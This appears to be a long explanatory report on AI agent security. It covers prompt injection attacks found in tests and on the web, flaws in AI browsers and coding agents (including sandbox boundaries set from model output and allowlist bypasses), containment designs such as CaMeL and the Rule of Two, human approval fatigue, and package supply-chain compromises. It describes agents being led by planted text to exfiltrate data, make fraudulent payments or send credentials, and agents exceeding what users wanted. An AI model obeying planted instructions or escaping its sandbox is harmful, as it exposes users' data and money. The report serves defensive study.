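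The test is harsher than a real deployment in some ways. The attacker always tried to make the agent do something harmless and unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutor. The team chose such goals because a model might refuse to steal data only because it recognises theft, and still follow an attacker's other instructions. Models may well resist real theft more often. The team also switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the Gemini models.

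A smaller test used AgentDojo's scenarios with those defences on. A weaker attacker with 25 tries broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99% of scenarios in the main test. The attacker, number of tries, goals and defences all differed between the two tests, so the result doesn't show how much the outside defences helped.

### What attackers have planted so far

Outside these tests, most of the hostile text that researchers have found is crude. Google searched several snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of known injections. The team then used Gemini to classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. The phrase search alone was nearly useless because most matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

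Many of the remaining texts were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the reader's files. Google thinks most of these came from individuals experimenting, and found few signs of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

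The method probably exaggerates how crude attackers are. It searches for well-known phrases, so it would miss the harmless-looking texts that beat the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email. Finding planted text doesn't mean an attack succeeded, since the scan doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it.

Another measurement suggests faster growth. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Google's trouble with false matches is a reason to be careful with any count of detections. The rise could also partly reflect a better detector or different customers.

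Some attackers do want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake software documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. In the other, a site impersonating the cryptocurrency service DeBank told agents to treat it as the real one.

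Zscaler ran its own test agent on 26 different models and sent it to the sites. Four models made the fraudulent payment. Two classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, though none did when they could compare it with the real site. An attacker who reaches many agents can make money even if only a few of them pay.

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which Cybersecurity Dive reported on in August 2026, describes generators for hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. An assistant may process a calendar invitation before its user has accepted it, so the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

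Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says that reports of prompt injection still come mostly from researchers. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. It also doubts that agents would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. But the malware scanners on VirusTotal found nothing wrong with that PDF, so a company can't rely on its ordinary virus scanner to catch files like it.

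### Attacks on products in use

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is the clearest case of indirect injection in a widely used product. Hive Security describes it as the first demonstration of a prompt injection attack on a production AI system that needed no click from the victim. The attack could take files from the user's OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams as well as email. The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects how bad such a theft could be, not whether one happened.

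In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four to the same flaw, which Adversa AI identifies as the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Adversa AI lists the subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, the poisoning of an agent's memory, and forged clicks in a browser extension. But the Claude for Chrome attack works through forged clicks, so the list may count it twice.

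The Claude for Chrome attack also fits the shared explanation poorly. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. Anthropic's extension didn't check whether a person had really clicked, which is an ordinary software flaw. A filter for hostile text wouldn't detect the attack, because the attack doesn't have to contain any.

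The victim must already have installed a malicious or compromised extension that can run on Claude's website. The Hacker News (2026) adds that Anthropic had limited outside extensions to the fixed tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, and that the user still has to approve the task in the default mode. Users who let Claude act without asking didn't have that protection.

Other research on AI browsers comes closer to the classic attack. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity used a comment on X to redirect OpenAI's Atlas browser, which then sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In another test, Atlas couldn't press Amazon's final purchase button, so it had Amazon's AI assistant place the order. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the problem is hard to patch because the browser is supposed to read pages and act on them.

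Makers of AI browsers and browser assistants respond differently to reported attacks. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* covers an attack that the security company LayerX reported to several of them. OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed or ignored the report on its Comet browser, three other companies didn't reply, and Anthropic's patch for its Chrome plugin failed. A buyer therefore can't assume that a published attack on an AI browser no longer works.

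### Whether weak filters stop what is common

Willison argues that a filter catching 99% of attacks is close to worthless, because an attacker will look for the 1% that get through and needs only one success. The adaptive tests support this claim when an attacker has chosen a particular target and keeps trying.

Most of the text in Google's scan is different, because the people who wrote it leave the same words on a page for any agent that visits and may never learn whether they worked. Google found those texts by searching for common phrases and then checking the matches with a model. A simple filter works in roughly the same way, so it would probably catch many of them. Nasr and colleagues also think filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks, even though they broke every filter they tested. Running the commercial filters on the texts that Google and Zscaler collected would test this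 directly.

Suppose Mara's employer receives 200 crude injection attempts a year and its filter stops 99% of them. Two still get through. That is a large improvement if the worst outcome is a strange summary, but if the assistant can send invoices to anyone, it could mean two thefts a year, which would be unacceptable. The employer should therefore set the assistant's permissions as if there were no filter.

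The benefit may also shrink. In Zscaler's fake documentation, the demand for payment fits the agent's coding task, which makes it harder for a filter to detect than a blunt order to send files. Sellers of attack tools could also test their output against popular filters before release. Their customers, paying $150 a month, wouldn't need much skill to get past those filters.

### From preventing injection to expecting it

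Official advice used to be more hopeful that prompt injection could be fixed. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". This was a warning, but it likened prompt injection to a problem that developers had largely solved. In December 2025, David C called the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to wait for a similar fix.

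He thinks the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected them, and it took about a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection. He says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

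Google takes a similar view of its own products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The DeepMind team draws the same lesson from its tests and advises against relying on hardened models alone. According to HackerDNA, OWASP concedes in its 2026 list that no reliable prevention exists, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the list's central recommendation is to limit what a misled model can do. OWASP had already advised removing unnecessary tools and permissions in its 2025 list, so mainly the emphasis has changed, and the test results justify that change.

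David C still recommends prevention, by marking untrusted text, alongside monitoring. He says attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal them early. The adaptive tests support this, because the attackers in them needed many tries. Monitoring would do less against a thief who practises on their own account with the same product, since Mara's employer would see only the finished message.

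Limits on what an agent can do have had less adversarial testing than filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to attack these limits as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked earlier defences, using an attacker who knows the rules the agent must follow. As of June 2026, the paper left open whether the limits would hold.

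## Limiting what agents may do and asking people to approve

Suppose Mara's employer also wants an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with the purchase orders in the accounting system, schedules payments, and writes to the supplier if the figures don't match. Anyone can email it a PDF, and no filter reliably stops hostile text from misleading a model, so the company has to plan for an invoice that misleads the agent.

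### Tools, permissions, sandboxes and lists of commands

Constantin reports that Steve Wilson, the OWASP co-lead, recommends containing agents with read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

For the invoice agent, fewer tools could mean a function that looks up one purchase order by its number instead of a connection that can query the whole database. Narrower permissions could mean an account that can create payments but can't edit suppliers' bank details. The policy check would be ordinary code that runs whenever the model requests a payment, and blocks the payment if the amount exceeds the purchase order or the bank account differs from the one on file. Hostile wording has no effect on this code, because the code only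 compares payment details with the company's records.

Coding agents are harder to contain in this way because they work through a shell, the text interface where programmers type commands. This single tool can read files, delete them and contact other computers. Makers of coding agents therefore rely on two other limits. An allowlist names the commands that the agent may run without asking. A sandbox uses the operating system to block access to files or networks, whatever the agent tries to run. In *Sandboxing*, the code editor company Zed points out that permissions for individual tools are of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script, whereas a sandbox doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

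According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, lets the agent read files but restricts writing to the project folder and blocks network access by default. A misled agent could still read a file of passwords, but it could not send them anywhere unless the user allowed network access.

Isolating an agent can make it less reliable and harder to maintain and monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic first ran its office assistant, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product became unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop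 outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also asked why their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now export event logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A reviewer with many agents to check can quickly find the dangerous ones by looking for those that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, known as the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported weaknesses of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route that let data out. They evidently found this easier than making the model harder to fool, which is practical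 support for the rule.

Nobody can make that repair for a user who connects tools from several makers, and Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging users to do this. Sometimes one connector is enough to expose private data. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code to outsiders.

Willison's idea partly inspired Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

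- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't run on its own and requires at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The words "change state" make a difference to the invoice agent. Suppose the company takes away its email tool and blocks its internet access. By Willison's test the agent is now fairly safe, because private data has no obvious way out (a strict reviewer might still object to the payment reference, which the payee can read). But the agent can still pay a forged invoice, so by Meta's test it has all three properties. The company could remove any one of them:

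| Property to remove | What the company would change | What it would lose or still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Accept invoices only from known suppliers | New suppliers have to wait, and a thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox still gets through |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Cut the agent off from the accounting system | The agent can't match invoices to orders, which was its job |
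| Changes and outside communication | Let the agent prepare payments for a person to release | Somebody has to look at every payment |

Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent could research suppliers on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's records. Any hostile text from the web would still be in the model's input and could distort its conclusions, but the agent could no longer send the records anywhere.

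Applied strictly, the two rules exclude many of the tasks people want agents to do. An inbox assistant that reads private mail can't answer strangers without supervision. A browser agent can't shop on unfamiliar websites while logged in to the user's accounts, and a coding agent can't read public bug reports and then publish fixes to a private product without supervision. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses don't fit the rules well, such as a background process where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

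The properties are also coarse. One customer's order and the whole payroll both count as private data, so two designs can get the same verdict even though one could do far more damage. An agent can also pass either test and still make harmful mistakes without an attacker, which is why Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, tries to keep an agent useful when all three properties hold. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program written by the first model. Suppose Mara asks the agent to summarise a supplier's latest invoice and send the summary to her colleague Tom. The first model sees only her request and writes a short program that fetches the invoice, has the second model summarise it and sends the summary to Tom. The second model reads the invoice but has no tools. If the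 invoice contains an instruction to copy in an outside address, the instruction may spoil the summary, but the program has no step that sends anything to that address.

This protects the order of actions but not the data they use. If Mara had asked the agent to reply to the address printed on the invoice, a forger could have chosen the recipient without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, explains that CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules. One rule might forbid sending payroll data to an address outside the company.

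The design suits tasks that the first model can plan without seeing the material. It works badly for a task like "read this email and do what it asks", because the agent would have to follow instructions in the email. Text that the agent reads can affect which branch of the program runs, but only if the first model has already written that branch.

### What tests of these designs found

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in CaMeL's original test on AgentDojo, it stopped nearly all the attacks while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks stayed comparable. Later work has tested the design on groups of agents and compared it with other limits outside the model.

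| Design | Test | Success rate of attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, which applies permission rules to each tool | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Not part of this result |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | MultiAgentDojo, a version for groups of agents | 12.9% → 0.2% | Some loss, generally smaller with stronger models |
| Multi-CaMeL, which also protects messages between agents | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.0% | Some loss, modest with the strongest models |
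| Data flow rules | Four benchmarks, including AgentDojo | 30–74% → 0.2–14% | Up to 12.7% better |
| Progent, adapted to a shell | INFUSE | No measurable reduction | 64–75% worse on three of four models |
| A simplified CaMeL, adapted to a shell | INFUSE | No measurable reduction | A smaller loss than Progent |

Progent's developers reported its AgentDojo result, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites. The MultiAgentDojo figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who also built an attack that no one would expect from the 0.2% average.

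The researchers set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the details to the outsider.

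Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without CaMeL's data rules, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. A rule against mailing applicants' details outside the company might have stopped the theft. Still, a team that protected each agent and looked only at the benchmark average would have thought the system was nearly safe.

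The data flow rules in the table come from *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, and an email the agent reads during checkout contains an instruction to buy diet pills. A request to buy the pills looks normal, but a data flow rule blocks it because the product number came from an email and not from the user's order history. The rule then tells the agent which records it may use. The agent can correct itself and buy the shirt, which helps explain why the success rate on ordinary tasks went up.

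The researchers wrote a small set of these rules by hand and used a model to generate the rest, starting from each benchmark's definition of a safe result. A company has no such definition and would have to work out for itself where a legitimate product number or bank account can come from. That is feasible for invoice processing but hard for a general assistant.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports the poor results for shells. A shell command can read a file, change it and send it away in a single line, so a rule about which tool may run gives less control. This probably explains part of the result, but the tests used simplified adaptations, and the researchers say their conclusions don't extend to every version of CaMeL or Progent. The only added defence that helped measurably was Meta's specially trained model, which Nasr and colleagues had already broken with adaptive attacks.

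The good results should be read with similar caution, because AgentDojo uses ready-made attacks. But CaMeL's main protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the hostile text shouldn't help an attacker much. An attacker would do better to look for a place where untrusted text still reaches the planning model, as it did in the three-agent test.

### Two coding agents whose limits failed

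The 2026 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* draws on CVEs and breach reports, whereas the previous year's edition listed plausible threats. According to the report's figures, as given in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents. The projects with the most security advisories are n8n, a workflow automation tool, with 57, followed by Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). These counts depend on how openly a project reports its flaws as well as on how many it has, so they can't show which product is safest.

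Two of the flaws in the report are in the containment itself. One is CVE-2026-22708 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that users can allow to run commands from an allowlist automatically. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, certain commands built into the shell could also run in this mode before version 2.3, even though they weren't on the list and nobody had approved them. A misled agent could use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. A trusted command could then do something quite different from what the user expected when adding it to the list. As Help Net Security puts it, the allowlist made the attack easier because the commands that the attacker needed were already approved.

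The design error was to trust commands by name while letting the agent change the conditions in which they ran. The NVD entry lists the fixed version but doesn't describe the fix. The general remedy is to control commands that change those conditions in the same way as any other command. According to a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* record, the agency knew of no exploitation when the flaw became public.

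Cursor's earlier documentation had warned users about the allowlist, saying that the company did "not consider it to be a security control", and its *Agent Security* page still describes these modes as best-effort guardrails. *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's announcement for version 2.0, explained that users were putting overly broad commands on their lists, and that the company would rather build a sandbox than extremely detailed lists. But Cursor also says that commands on the allowlist skip the sandbox, so a user who adds a command to avoid approving it each time also removes the stronger protection.

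The other flaw is CVE-2025-59532 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Its sandbox was meant to let the agent write only inside the folder where the user had started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead use a folder specified in the model's output as the boundary. A misled model could therefore move the boundary, then write files and run commands wherever the Codex program had permission. The flaw did not affect the block on network access. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has based the boundary on the folder where the user started the session.

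### A permitted address and an early start

Anthropic describes a similar failure with an allowlist of internet addresses. The list for Claude Cowork included Anthropic's servers, which the agent needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to those servers with the attacker's account key. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own credential. It concludes that allowing an address means allowing every function available there.

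In another group of cases, Claude Code acted on a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so settings that an attacker had put in a shared project could run commands before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a similar flaw that Manifold Security reported to Cursor in 2026. Cursor closed the report as informative and later fixed the problem without publishing an advisory, so the flaw would be missing from any count of advisories.

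Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, and that the flaws were in the parts it had written itself. The fault in Codex was also in OpenAI's own code for choosing the isolation boundary.

### Whether a checklist would have prevented the errors

OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency tells developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as those that run shell commands. Cursor could have avoided its flaw by following that advice, but its agent would have been much less useful to programmers. For a team that has already decided to offer a shell, the advice to minimise tools and permissions seems to mean using an allowlist of commands. The advice doesn't warn that the agent might change what the listed commands do.

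The same OWASP entry tells developers not to rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. This advice is closer to the Codex error, and a careful reviewer might have applied it to the folder name. But Codex enforced its limit outside the model, through a sandbox, so a team could have ticked that item in good faith even though the sandbox took its boundary from the model's output.

CWE, the general catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the Cursor error more exactly as "External Control of System or Configuration Setting", one of the six weakness types in the NVD entry. A checklist for agents could cover both flaws with two rules: the agent must not be able to change the environment in which approved commands run, and nothing the model writes may set or widen the model's own limits. A reviewer could check the second rule by listing every sandbox setting and tracing where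 its value comes from.

These rules would not have caught Cowork's uploads, because reviewers would have needed to ask what else a permitted address can do. The rules would also have missed the early settings, where events happened in the wrong order. A list with a line for every such case would soon be too long for a small team, which is a fair argument for using established isolation software and reviewing the home-made parts most closely.

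### How often people approve

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked for the user's approval before the agent wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests according to two Anthropic articles from earlier in 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

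Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research firm gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

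Anthropic published the result to support replacing approval requests with its own product. The testers also worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer might be more careful when their own files are. But the stakes were the same early and late in a session, so low stakes can't easily explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests.

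When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox already contained. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but the study suggests that this isn't enough, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests.

Many users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in that mode. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. A company that lists "human approval" as a control should check these settings before relying on it.

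The Rule of Two relies on human approval when the agent is most exposed. If staff at Mara's company reviewed payments as badly as the testers reviewed commands, they would stop about one in seven fraudulent payments. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, but its rule sets no minimum standard for approval, so a company can comply by adding an approval button.

### Automatic reviewers and better requests

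Anthropic's substitute for human approval, auto mode, uses a second model to check each risky action. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the second model directly. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases, this version identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

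When Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against Claude models in auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without its extra safeguards, so the test can't show how much auto mode helped. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a similar automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted to the reviewer might succeed more often.

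Neither kind of review helps much when the user has been deceived. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a tester emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. One of its steps told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer looking for departures from the user's wishes would find none, but a network block would still have stopped the theft.

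People may judge requests better when the requests are rarer and easier to understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans.

For invoices, ordinary code could release a payment when the amount matches an open purchase order and the bank account matches the one on file. This arguably counts as another reliable means of validation, which Meta accepts in place of human approval. A person would review only the exceptions, such as a supplier with new bank details. The approval request should show the old and new account numbers from the company's records, because a model that has read a forged invoice may repeat the forger's explanation for the change. The reviewer should call the supplier on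 a number the company already had.

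## Compromised packages, tools and models

Policy checks and approval steps protect Mara's employer only if nobody has tampered with the software around the model, and most of that software is written by strangers. A developer building the invoice agent would install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and connect the agent to tools, often through MCP servers that other people wrote. The model would probably come from another company, which trained it on data the developer has never seen. An attacker who tampers with any of these has compromised the product before it receives a hostile invoice.

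### What checklists advise

Checklists give much the same advice for packages, tools and models. OWASP tells developers to examine models and data, and their suppliers, before using them. According to SC Media, OWASP also recommends an inventory called an AI bill of materials, signatures on adapters (small files that change how a model behaves) and scans of proposed code changes. A signature lets users confirm who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. General software guidance adds pinning, which means naming the exact version to install so that new releases don't arrive automatically.

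Australia's cyber security agency published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries have since co-signed it. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that a March revision added advice to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise and how to apply them, and refers staff to other documents for technical detail. A small team installing a mail tool must still decide whether to check the tool's code, its author or its next update.

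### A mail tool that copied every message

Companies use Postmark to send email. On 15 September 2025, a developer called "phanpak" uploaded a package named postmark-mcp to npm. It was a copy of Postmark's own MCP server, which lets an AI assistant send mail. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. The Hacker News (2025) gives these dates. Koi, the security company that found the theft, describes the package as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

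Koi emphasises that the first fifteen versions were clean. They covered only about two days, though a tool could, as Koi warns, be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. A developer who read the code during those two days would have found nothing wrong. Asking Postmark would have revealed that the package was fake, because Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. Looking up the author would have been less reliable, since Koi found a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

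Other details could have prompted the question. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan record for one of the clean versions, lists a single contributor, a very recent publication date and no declared source repository. ReversingLabs captured this record after the discovery, and many legitimate new packages would look the same. But a company could reasonably stop and check before giving such a package access to its outgoing mail.

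Nobody knows how much mail the developer received. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool.

The theft would also have got past several of the controls that protect Mara's invoices. The package added the extra recipient after the model had called it to send the message, so a person approving the draft would have seen only the intended address. A policy check between the model and the tool would also have received only that address. The copies went out through Postmark's genuine service, so a network rule that allowed Postmark would have let them through. A check on recipients at the mail service could have caught them.

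A scanner that only looks up CVE numbers would also have missed postmark-mcp, which has no CVE number, according to Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025). Separate databases of malicious packages do list it, but some of their entries may not describe real attacks. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that impersonated an official MCP database server and sent out basic details of each machine that installed it. The receiving address contains the word "canary", so this may have been a researcher's experiment.

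### How attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credential

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the package linked to the Mercor breach, to PyPI. These versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner from the company Aqua Security. The accounts in Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) and in Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give this sequence:

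1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system and took an access token.
2. On 1 March, Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft and replaced their credentials, but missed some.
3. On 19 March, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds.
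4. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy, which could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
5. On 24 March, the attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without going through the project's release process.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in their own build process: every step shared one environment, the publishing credentials were permanent and visible to any step, and the build did not pin Trivy to a particular version. They present this as their understanding while the investigation was still going on. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the exposed credential to Trivy, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with making the same connection.

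LiteLLM's maintainers followed standard advice by scanning their code, and attackers got in through the scanner. Scanning is still worth doing, but a scanner is third-party software like any other package, and it doesn't need access to publishing credentials. LiteLLM is now separating its security scans from its releases.

Many projects had pinned the Trivy build component to a version label, but this might not have protected them, because a project's owner, or a thief with the owner's access, can move a label to different code. Aqua Security recommends pinning to a commit hash, a long fingerprint calculated from the code. It also warns that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected labels. A checklist that only tells developers to pin their dependencies leaves out the need to pin to a commit hash.

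### How long the malicious versions were available

Dholakia and Jaff say that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, gives 46 minutes in *LiteLLM Hack* and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI puts the time at 2 hours and 32 minutes and the downloads at more than 119,000. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since PyPI blocked the packages.

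LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions, but their default search period ends at 12:44 UTC. By PyPI's timing, the packages were available until about 13:11, so a company that changed the date in a script but not the end time could miss installations from the last half hour or so. The written advice on the same page is safer because it treats any installation up to 16:00 as suspect.

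Neither download total measures the number of victims, because one company's build servers may install the same package many times a day, and because the malicious code in one of the two versions ran only if the user loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. In the other version, it ran as soon as Python started.

### Which measures protected LiteLLM's users

Pinning protected a lot of people. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it installs fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack fetched the newest version automatically. The figures fit together, since LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute:

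119,000 ÷ (152 minutes × 1,700) ≈ 46%

Many developers also receive LiteLLM as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. A lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect component, would have protected a developer who had created one before the attack. But if that developer publishes a library, the lock file doesn't protect the people who install it. PyPI adds that a proper lock file must also contain a fingerprint of each component, which the output of the common command *pip freeze* lacks.

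PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. A cooldown that long would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, another package in the same series of attacks, whose malicious release lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. But it would have failed with postmark-mcp, whose malicious version appeared nine days before OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) and Snyk's entry, both dated 26 September.

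A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. FutureSearch says the LiteLLM malware was noticed because a bug made it start endless copies of itself. A tool that quietly adds a recipient is much harder to notice. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining a cooldown with vulnerability scanning. Some update tools already skip the wait for security fixes.

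An inventory could have shown a company that its products contained LiteLLM, though it would not have kept the malware out. It might still have missed a build server that installed a malicious version and discarded it a few minutes later, after the attackers had copied the server's keys.

### Nx and the limits of signing

FutureSearch argues that LiteLLM could have prevented the attack with Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts uploads only from a project's approved build process and uses short-lived credentials. There would then have been no permanent PyPI token to steal through Trivy. An earlier attack on Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installations a week, suggests that this isn't always enough.

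On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated checks on GitHub. This let them run the project's publishing process with their own script, which stole the project's npm token. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the company's account of the attack, the attackers then published malicious packages that remained available for four hours. The packages collected credentials and tried to use AI tools on victims' machines. Even if Nx had already replaced its token with Trusted Publishers, attackers with this much control might have been able to publish through the approved process. Nx has since adopted Trusted Publishers and also requires a person to approve every release with a second login factor.

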